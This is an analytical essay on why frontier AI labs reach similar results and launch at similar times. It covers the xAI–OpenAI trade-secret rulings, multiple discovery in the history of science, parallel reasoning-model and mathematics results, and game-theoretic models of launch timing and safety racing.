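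Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any of the material. Tishler points out that xAI's own tactics made it hard to argue that OpenAI had used what Li allegedly took. xAI had obtained an order that kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer, so Li never worked there.

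xAI amended its complaint in March, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the new allegations concerned OpenAI's questions about Li's past work, which the judge considered a routine part of hiring. xAI filed an appeal in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

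The rulings establish only that xAI failed to allege enough to hold OpenAI responsible, so OpenAI may still have learned something from xAI. They also leave labs a legal way to learn from each other, since a lab can ask job candidates about projects they have worked on. Some American states allow a former employer to argue that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. California does not, so the employer has to show that the secrets reached the rival or that the rival used them.

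OpenAI is also in a dispute with Apple, though over consumer devices. Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking its secrets. OpenAI countersued on 27 November 2026, alleging that Apple had learned of OpenAI's plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple. Apple denies the counterclaims, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

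### Telling a spillover from an independent discovery

Two labs that build the same thing may have learned how from each other or worked it out separately. The order of events can rule out some explanations. Most of the American models that the agencies listed for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Those models could have contributed to later updates, but only the listed GPT-4 variants could have contributed to the original R1.

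A lab is more likely to have used a rival's knowledge if its project began, or changed direction, after that knowledge became available. Launch order is a poor guide to this. Courts have sometimes inferred copying from the speed of development. Tishler describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide sued AllRide, which WeRide's former chief executive had founded. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed such a system independently in that time, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction.

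The same reasoning is risky with frontier labs. Some of Google's partners already had its model before Google's one-day jump on Epoch AI's index in October, but an outsider who knew only the launch dates might find that jump implausibly fast.

An investigator would next check whether the lab had access to the rival's work, since a lab can't copy something it never saw. Signs of access include a new hire from the right team, a shared supplier or unusual use of the rival's product. But access is weak evidence of copying, because nearly every frontier lab employs former employees of the others, and all of them can buy the others' products.

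The most useful evidence of copying is a shared detail with no good reason to be there. AllRide mounted its radar on the front centre of the roof, like WeRide and unlike most competitors, and WeRide's code worked only with the radar there. In another case Tishler cites, Autodesk sued a software company whose products had the same bugs as its own. Programmers working independently may write the same correct code but are unlikely to make the same series of arbitrary mistakes.

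A shared detail is stronger evidence of copying when fewer independent developers would choose it. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a lab copied a method, then finds a detail that a copier would certainly share but only one in five independent developers would choose. The odds rise to 5 to 20. With three unrelated details of this kind, they reach 125 to 20, a probability of about 86%. A detail that nine in ten independent developers would choose, such as using a transformer, barely changes the odds. An investigator who compares thousands of details will also find some that match by chance.

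It is harder to tell from shared mistakes and phrases whether one language model copied another, because models trained on the same public text share them without any copying. Even a model's calling itself Claude is weak evidence of distillation, since the web now contains many conversations with Claude. Training logs and internal messages would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless a lawsuit gets past its first stage.

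Labs could make the test easier by planting arbitrary details. The three US agencies recommended that labs secretly vary the style or reasoning of their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. If a competitor's next model reproduced a pattern that a lab had shown only to those accounts, coincidence and shared training text would be unlikely explanations.

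## The same result at several labs within months

Scientists often make the same discovery separately and at about the same time, so two labs reaching the same result within months is only weak evidence that either learned from the other. OpenAI's first reasoning model prompted rivals to build their own, mostly with methods they already had. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind independently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their results coincided because the contest set the date. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted a famous hypothesis about computation. They probably did so independently, though Anthropic seems to have timed its paper in response to OpenAI's.

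### Multiple discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention becomes close to inevitable once its ingredients exist and enough capable people want it. For example, several inventors built steamboats once there were good steam engines.

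Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, are the norm. Many discoveries that seem to have a single author repeat forgotten or unpublished work. Other scientists drop a project when they see the result in print, which leaves no record that they would have reached it too. Merton also pointed out that scientists act as if they expect others to make the same discovery, since they hurry to publish and worry about being beaten. A multiple is also hidden when an AI lab cancels a project because a rival has just launched the same thing.

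### How many doubles chance would produce

Suppose that a possible discovery has many people working towards it, each with a small chance of success, and that μ of them would succeed on average. If they work separately, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Nobody makes the discovery with probability e^(−μ), and exactly one person makes it with probability μe^(−μ). Of the discoveries that somebody makes, the share made more than once is therefore

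(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ)).

If one success is expected, the Poisson formula gives a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of at least one success is therefore 63%, and about 42% of discoveries (26 divided by 63) will be multiples. If two successes are expected, the share rises to 69%. The formula is not exact for a group as small as the frontier labs, but it is close. Five labs with a 20% chance each also expect one success between them, and 39% of their discoveries would be multiples.

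In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared this model with 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber had collected. Price imagined 1,000 possible discoveries, each with one expected success.

| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's list | Chance model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The fit is good up to four discoverers, but less impressive than it looks. Price could choose the number of possible discoveries, so the totals were bound to be close, and several other models could produce numbers that fall this quickly.

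The psychologist Dean Simonton repeated the exercise with 579 multiples in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) and found that a μ of about 0.8 fit best. At that value, 45% of possible discoveries are never made, and about 35% of those made are multiples. This goes against both earlier claims, since it implies that discoveries are far from inevitable and that most of those made have only one discoverer.

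The model assumes that one person's success has no effect on anyone else's chances. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested this assumption in *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* (1983). A model in which each success makes another less likely fitted the historical record better, as one would expect if scientists hear that a discovery has been made and move on to something else. Faster communication should then reduce the number of discoveries made independently by many people, and shorten the time between the first and last of them to make the same discovery.

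The longer a lab keeps a result to itself, the more likely a rival is to find it independently. If the rival would need T days on average to find the result, and the first lab stays silent for d days, the chance that the rival finds it in that time is 1 − e^(−d/T). If the average is 60 days, that chance is less than 2% when the first lab announces after a day and 63% when it waits 60 days.

Shared inputs also make multiples more common, even if the average number of successes stays the same. Suppose half of the possible discoveries are out of everyone's reach and the other half have two expected successes each. The average is still one, but 69% of the discoveries made will be multiples instead of 42%. A new chip or a published method can divide problems this way by putting some within every lab's reach at once.

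### The same thing, found separately?

The main objection to all these lists is that many of their entries group discoveries that were neither the same nor independent. Historians credit a dozen people with discovering energy conservation in the 1830s and 1840s, but Thomas Kuhn found in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) that few of them had said the same thing. Some had a general law, some had a number for converting work into heat, and some had little more than a conviction that nature's forces are connected. The economist Jacob Schmookler made a similar complaint about Ogburn and Thomas's list, whose entries often name a broad class of invention, such as the steamboat, and so count different inventions as the same one.

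It is easy to make the same mistake with AI products. Half a dozen inventors came up with "a model that reasons" within half a year, but a particular training formula may have had only one inventor.

Independence also comes in degrees. Darwin and Wallace both credited Malthus's essay on population, so their theories had a common source even though neither took the idea from the other. A lab's result can be independent, prompted or copied. It is independent if the lab would have got it at about the same time without its rival. It is prompted if the lab started the work, or put much more effort into it, because it had learned that the result was possible. It is copied if the lab used the rival's method, data or outputs.

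### Reasoning models

OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September 2024 with a post called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. On the AIME, a hard math competition for American high school students, the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and the full o1 solved 74% at the first attempt. Rivals released similar models over the next five and a half months.

| Lab | Reasoning model | Launch | Days after o1-preview |
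|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3, with a thinking mode | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

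These labs could learn quite a lot from OpenAI's post. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Charts in the post showed that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI left out the algorithm, the training problems and the size of the model. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

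DeepSeek and Moonshot both published their methods in January. In both methods, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program or another model checks whether each one is correct. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Older methods usually needed a second network to predict how well the model should do on each problem. Both labs replaced that network with the average reward across the model's answers to the problem.

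For an answer with reward r, DeepSeek's formula uses

(r − group average) / group standard deviation,

while the main term in Moonshot's uses only r − group average. If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's method gives the right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, compared with 0.75 and −0.25 in Moonshot's. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

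DeepSeek and Moonshot also left out the same two techniques, a grader that scores each step of the reasoning and a search through branching lines of thought like a chess program's. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other, a reasonable guess given that OpenAI had published work on step-by-step grading in 2023. DeepSeek wrote that it had tried both and could not make them work at scale, and Moonshot reported good results without either.

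Beyond that, the two projects differed. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero using only rewards, with no examples of reasoning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and several later rounds of training. Moonshot began with examples, trained its model on images as well as text, and put much of its effort into handling very long answers and then shortening them. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, and Moonshot's model scored 77.5%. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, but Moonshot didn't offer its model for download.

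DeepSeek and Moonshot published their January papers at the same time, so neither could have copied the method from the other's. *DeepSeekMath* may explain the resemblance, since DeepSeek had described its group-average method there in February 2024 and Moonshot could have read it. The paper also shows that DeepSeek had its central training algorithm seven months before o1 came out.

Other labs had also started similar work. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley published a study of the benefits of giving models extra thinking time. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, so attentive rivals had some warning before September.

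Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, wrote on the Chinese website Zhihu that a co-founder of the company had found more than a year earlier that long written reasoning worked. But long answers were expensive to generate, and Moonshot gave priority to other things. By his account, the launch of o1 gave the lab a reason to spend money on an idea it already had.

People in the industry often compare this to the four-minute mile, which nobody had run until Roger Bannister did in May 1954. John Landy broke Bannister's record 46 days later. But Landy had been running within about two seconds of four minutes since 1952, so he can't have learned much about running from Bannister. DeepSeek seems to have been similarly close already, since its first preview came only ten weeks after o1's.

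The rival reasoning models were therefore mostly prompted by o1, though copying is harder to rule out for individual pieces. The American agencies' distillation accusations cover R1, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. However, R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards alone, and outsiders soon repeated the effect on a small scale. Within days of the paper, a group at Berkeley got a model with 3 billion parameters to teach itself an arithmetic game for less than $30 of computing. A lab with a strong pretrained model could therefore get started without seeing o1's hidden reasoning.

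Launching on the same Monday needs less explanation, because both companies had reason to finish before Lunar New Year. If each had picked a weekday at random from the four weeks before the holiday, they would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of picking the same day.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In 2025, students took the exam on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

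The 2025 gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were foreseeable, because Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 in July 2024, one point short of gold. Those systems needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on a single problem. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. OpenAI attributed its result to general reinforcement learning and more computing power while the model was thinking. Google described training on multi-step reasoning and a method that explores several lines of thought in parallel.

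OpenAI announced its result first, at about 1am in California on Saturday 19 July, after three former medallists had graded its model's proofs. Google followed on Monday 21 July with marks from the Olympiad's own graders. Google's model had already answered the problems before OpenAI's announcement, and two days is far too short to train a new one in response, so neither announcement affected the other lab's score.

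The identical scores mean little. Strong contestants could solve five of the problems, but almost none of them solved the sixth, so 35 was an unsurprising score for a good model.

The shared date is also weak evidence that the labs reached this level at the same time, because the contest is held only once a year, in July. If one lab reached gold-medal standard in September and another the following June, both would announce it in the same week of July, despite having reached it nine months apart.

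Other evidence suggests that the gap was shorter. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 problems to models already on sale. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 13 points, well short of a bronze medal. But Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, two researchers in Los Angeles, soon got the same model to solve five of the six problems by having it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs. Evidently, a model already on sale in the summer of 2025 could solve most of the problems, given the right method and enough computing power.

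An argument followed about the etiquette of announcing the results. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the company had held back its result because the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the scores and the students had been applauded. Harmonic, a smaller company whose system also reached gold standard, said the board had asked participating companies to wait until 28 July, which Harmonic did.

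OpenAI had not joined the official arrangement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had told one organiser of its plans, that the organiser had asked it to wait until the closing ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Both accounts can be true, since the organiser and the board may have asked for different things. But OpenAI, which arranged its own grading, announced two days before the lab that used the official graders and nine days before one that kept to the board's date. The order of the announcements therefore reflects how each lab handled the request, and doesn't show which model was good enough first.

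### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

Researchers mostly believed the hypothesis and used it to argue that many other problems were hard. To refute it, a lab had to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so that it eventually beats every choice of c. Lance Fortnow explained OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it takes

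2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks to zero as n grows, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 1 when n is 65,536 and reaches a half only when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Nobody would have noticed this by trying the method on practical problems.

The two papers pass Kuhn's test better than most multiple discoveries. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the same hypothesis, and both labs' methods also solve the harder problem of counting solutions. Both labs checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

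The dates are unusually good, although most of them come from the labs themselves:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI releases solutions to 372 other open problems |
| 16 October | An internal Claude model finds Anthropic's core algorithm |
| 25 October | Date on OpenAI's paper |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its refutation |
| 26 October, 10:12pm in California | Anthropic's paper goes online |

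Anthropic's model had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced anything about the hypothesis, so it can't have used OpenAI's paper. Anthropic describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent, and says that its own model worked without human input. Somebody still had to choose the problem, and the October release was a good reason to try more famous problems in the field, because it had shown that a rival's model could solve them. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, another central conjecture in the theory of hard problems.

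It is less clear when OpenAI found its algorithm. The date on a paper is normally when somebody finished writing it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* says that the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to study the result, and that these experts advised it on the release. That must have taken at least a little time before 26 October. People outside the company therefore knew about the result, and a rumour could have reached Anthropic. But a rumour could have influenced Anthropic's discovery only if OpenAI had its result before 16 October.

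Most experts thought the hypothesis was true, so a model told to investigate it might have spent its effort trying to prove it. A lab that heard somebody had refuted it would have known to look for a refutation instead. In mathematics, a hint like this can save months of work, so it is hard to separate prompted results from independent ones.

On the available record, though, the two results look independent. Anthropic had not published its algorithm when OpenAI announced, and OpenAI had not published anything that Anthropic could have used on 16 October. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens to find the core algorithm, which would cost $700 at the $50 per million that the company charged for Fable 5.1. That excludes failed attempts and other problems, but if one successful run costs so little, any lab with a good enough model can afford to try every famous problem it can think of.

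Two labs that try the same large set of problems will almost certainly solve some of the same ones. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems it got, so the company must have tried more than 3,720 to get 372 solutions. If a rival tried the same problems and solved a random tenth of them, the two labs would share about 37 solutions. In practice they would share more, because a problem that is easier for one model is usually easier for the other.

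Anthropic had the core algorithm for ten days, during which its researchers worked with Claude on the presentation, and then put the paper online on the evening of OpenAI's announcement. The paper mentions OpenAI's result, so someone edited it after hearing the news. Most likely Anthropic made the discovery independently but published when it did because OpenAI had gone first.

### Rumours and same-day proofs

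Rumours of other solutions seem to have prompted a result at OpenAI in September. On the 8th, the company announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a smooth flow in these equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, within a finite time. By the company's own account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), its researchers had heard that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions worth $1 million each, had been solved. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones, with roughly 10,000 agents and a budget in the millions of dollars.

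The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced solutions to several closely related problems twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster had worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and with various AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged in a statement that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI before they could publish.

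The disagreement is about what the rumours contained. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had solved a famous problem, the rumours prompted its proof. If it also heard how and used that information, at least part of the proof was copied. Similar methods wouldn't prove copying, because both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. The results also differ, so Kuhn's objection fully applies here.

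The next pair came on 23 November. Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s called VP≠VNP, and OpenAI published its own later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It says that the additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grow faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave the two bounds. Anthropic proved that the number of operations is at least

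exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))),

where Ω again allows for a constant multiplier, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power of n equals exp(c log n), so any exponent above 1 on the logarithm is enough to prove the conjecture. The larger exponent makes Anthropic's the stronger result.

Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, on a first and partial reading. Both proofs compress a computation and then use diagonalization, a very old way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. But OpenAI more likely had its own proof ready, or nearly ready, than copied Anthropic's published paper that afternoon. If it had copied the paper, it would have had little reason to settle for a weaker bound.

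Two such pairs within a month are hard to explain by chance. If the second lab had been equally likely to publish on any of 30 days, the odds of matching the first lab's date would be 1 in 30, and the odds of matching it both times would be 1 in 900. The 30-day window is arbitrary, and people noticed these two pairs among a great many results. Even so, the simplest explanation is that a lab with a finished proof publishes it as soon as a rival does, because a later proof would look like a copy.

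Labs could remove much of the doubt about who knew what by publishing a hash, which is a short code calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, and in practice no other document produces the same one. If Anthropic had posted the hash of its algorithm on 16 October, anyone could have confirmed the date ten days later. Galileo used a similar method in 1610, when he sent Kepler a scrambled sentence about Saturn that established the date of his discovery without giving it away.

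## What economic theory and other industries say about launch timing

Two labs can launch on the same day without any contact if each would lose more by launching after the other than it would gain from further testing. With three or more rivals, launches can cluster even when every firm would prefer to launch alone. But film studios, whose release dates economists have studied closely, mostly space out their releases. It also isn't clear that an AI lab loses many users when a rival launches.

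### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a working model that would benefit from another month of testing. Each must decide whether to launch now or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows their profits in arbitrary units, with lab A's first.

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 12, 12 | 8, 13 |
| A launches now | 13, 8 | 10, 10 |

If lab B waits, lab A gets 13 by launching and 12 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 10 by launching and 8 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so each lab does better by launching whatever the other does. Both launch and get 10, although each would have got 12 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The labs would need an agreement to wait, but they launch together without one, even though an outsider who saw the two launches might suspect an agreement.

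The result depends on the expected loss from an early launch being small. Let x be the expected loss from failures that the skipped tests would have caught. If x is below 1, both labs still launch early. If x is above 2, waiting is better whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, each lab does better by matching its rival, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. At 1.5, it should wait only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. If a serious failure would mean a loss of 20, waiting is better whatever the rival does once skipping the tests raises the probability of that failure by more than 10 percentage points.

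Labs also meet again. Suppose each lab waits as long as the other has always waited, and launches early in every round after a breach. A lab that breaks the pattern gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If a lab values each round at δ times the one before, breaking the pattern doesn't pay when

2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least a third. Even quite impatient labs could therefore keep waiting without discussing it. But each would have to know when the other had launched early, and labs seldom know how much testing a rival had planned.

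The result also depends on how much a lab loses by launching late. If a lab that waits while its rival launches gets 11 instead of 8, its best choice is to do the opposite of its rival, so the two launch on different dates. The game has only two possible dates, whereas on a real calendar, labs in a hurry would each launch as soon as they were ready, possibly on different days.

### Why three firms can bunch when two do not

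In a preemption game, each firm can move at any date and gains by moving before its rivals. The standard version comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). In that model, two firms decide when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the first to adopt has the market to itself until the second follows.

Economists solve the game backwards, starting with the firm that adopts second. Once its rival has adopted, that firm picks whatever date suits it best. The first firm can't wait for its own ideal date, because its rival would do better to adopt just before then than to come second. This threat pushes the first adoption earlier, to the date at which going first is so expensive that coming second is just as good.

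*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) gives an example in which a firm earns 440 per period alone and 300 when it shares the market. Under the paper's cost formula, the first firm would prefer to adopt at time 11.4, but the race to be first forces it to adopt at 10.1. The second firm adopts at 13.0, so the race brings the first adoption forward without making the two firms adopt at the same time.

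Fudenberg and Tirole found one exception. If the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms may adopt together at a late date, each holding back because moving early would only lead the other to follow. This can happen only if each firm already earns profits that the other's move would reduce, as labs with models on sale probably do.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found another way that dates can coincide when there are at least three firms. The table shows the dates their formulas give for two of their examples.

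| Profit with one, two and three firms in the market | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440, 300, 150 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| 440, 240, 150 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 15.9 |

In the first row, coming second is much better than coming third, so the firms race for second place and its date moves earlier, to 11.0. To be alone in first place, a firm would have to move even earlier and pay more, only to earn 440 instead of 300 for a short period. That isn't worth it, so the first two firms move together. In the second row, second place is worth less, so the race for it is weaker and the first firm has a longer period alone. The first two firms stop moving together when the profit with two firms falls to about 280.

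In general, two consecutive entries happen at the same time if competition for the later place moves its date up to or before the ideal date for the earlier place. With more firms, groups of simultaneous entries can be larger and can form anywhere in the sequence except at the end.

Adding a third firm doesn't make the leader move sooner here. With profits of 440 and 300, the first move comes at 10.1 with two firms and 11.0 with three. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) proves that, in one standard kind of market, adding competitors beyond two never brings the first entry forward. All the later entries come sooner than would be best for society.

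These ties aren't accidental, because in the model only one firm succeeds when several try to move at once. The others see this and then decide whether to follow at the same instant. The launches of 22 September looked much like this, with one lab going first and the other following within about an hour.

The model partly fits AI labs, because there are few of them, they can see each other's launches, and a given level of ability gets cheaper to produce over time. But each firm in the model moves only once, while the six labs in the launch calendar each made five to nine main launches in a year. The model's firms are also identical and know one another's costs and profits. *Sunk costs, entry and clustering* (2023) shows that if three firms' entry costs differ enough, they always enter in order from the lowest cost to the highest. *Preemption Games with Private Information* covers firms whose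 technical progress is secret and partly due to luck, which is closer to the situation of labs with unreleased models.

A preemption game is therefore better at explaining when labs enter a new kind of market, such as the one for reasoning models, than why two labs launch on the same day. It also weakens a common argument for spillovers. Researchers who studied machine tools, banks' cash machines and supermarket scanners found that firms adopted faster once a rival had done so, and they took this as a sign that firms learn from each other or that customers do. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that firms competing to be the next to adopt could produce the same pattern without any learning. A burst of AI launches after a rival's could likewise come from either spillovers or preemption.

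### What racing does to caution

In the two-lab game, the loss from skipping tests was fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams choose how much risk to take. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

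Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

with complete safety as the upper limit. More teams mean less caution, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by gambling.

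The next table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. When μ is 2, capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the risk of disaster because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 brings a 70% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Public benchmarks give frontier labs roughly this kind of information, and the leaders' scores are close.

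With five teams, halving enmity cuts the three risks to 20%, 44% and 45%. Both main results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If enmity and the importance of capability are both low, public information can be safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

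The model describes one race with one winner, so it probably exaggerates the pressure on labs that launch repeatedly and can earn good money in second place. It applies to launch dates only to the extent that launching sooner means testing less.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a real race, among biologists trying to be first to publish the shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with standard measures of each structure's quality, and estimated in advance how important each protein was likely to be. The more important proteins attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but produced lower-quality structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that it was caused by the race rather than by some difficulty peculiar to important proteins.

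### Film studios mostly keep apart

Release timing should matter even more to film studios than to AI labs. Cinemas charge about the same for every film, so studios can't compete on price, and an average film earns almost 40% of its American box office revenue in its first week. In *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, Einav (2002) studied 1,956 films that opened across the United States between 1985 and 1999, and had the history of announced release dates for 1,897 of them.

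Studios first announced a specific release date about five months ahead on average, or six for the biggest films. Some announced early to deter rivals from opening on a good weekend. More than 60% of the films changed their date at least once, and three quarters of the changes were by a month or less. Einav argued that most of these changes were strategic, because films moved earlier about as often as later, while production delays would mainly push them back.

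Film studios face a trade-off between opening when many people go to the cinema and opening when competition is weak. In a 1998 model by Robert Krider and Charles Weinberg, the stronger of two films should open at the start of the high season and the weaker one should often wait, but two strong films may do best to open together at the peak. In Belleflamme and Paolini's (2018) model, too, films either open together at the peak or stagger their openings. In their data on more than 1,500 American films in ten countries, films with bigger budgets opened closer to the peaks.

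*Strategic Microscheduling of Movies* (Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward, 2017) compared the number of films opening each week with a chance model, a comparison one can also make for AI launches. On average, 4.5 films opened each week. Weeks with six or more openings were rarer than chance would produce, and weeks with three to five were more common. The studios evidently avoided the most crowded weeks.

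In a well-known case, two films starring Leonardo DiCaprio, *Gangs of New York* and *Catch Me If You Can*, were both due to open on Christmas Day 2002. Miramax, the studio behind *Gangs of New York*, waited six months for DreamWorks to move *Catch Me If You Can*, then changed its own film's date.

Dürr and colleagues estimated that rescheduled films earned about $6 million, or 6.5%, more than they would have on their original dates. They used a statistical model of demand to predict what the films would have earned on those dates, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

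Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, found that film releases were too concentrated around big holiday weekends, and that moving some by one or two weeks would have raised revenue. Studios can all crowd into the same weekend because they want the same audience, even when they would earn more by spreading out.

If AI labs avoided one another's launch dates as studios do, they would share dates less often than chance predicts. The year of launches up to October 2026 is too short a period to show whether this happens. Labs have less reason than studios to avoid one another, since a model can earn money for months after its first week. They also have less opportunity, because a lab may learn of a rival's launch only when it happens, while studios announce their dates months ahead.

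### Giving defenders a head start

A lab can also release a model to different groups at different times. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for models that can find security flaws in software. Such a model helps attackers exploit flaws and defenders fix them. Defenders need more time, because they have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it.

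In their game, a lab can release a model to attackers and defenders at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both. The two sides then race over up to three flaws in weekly rounds. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for each week it keeps the model from the public. Releasing better models to both sides at once raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while defenders ended up hardly better off.

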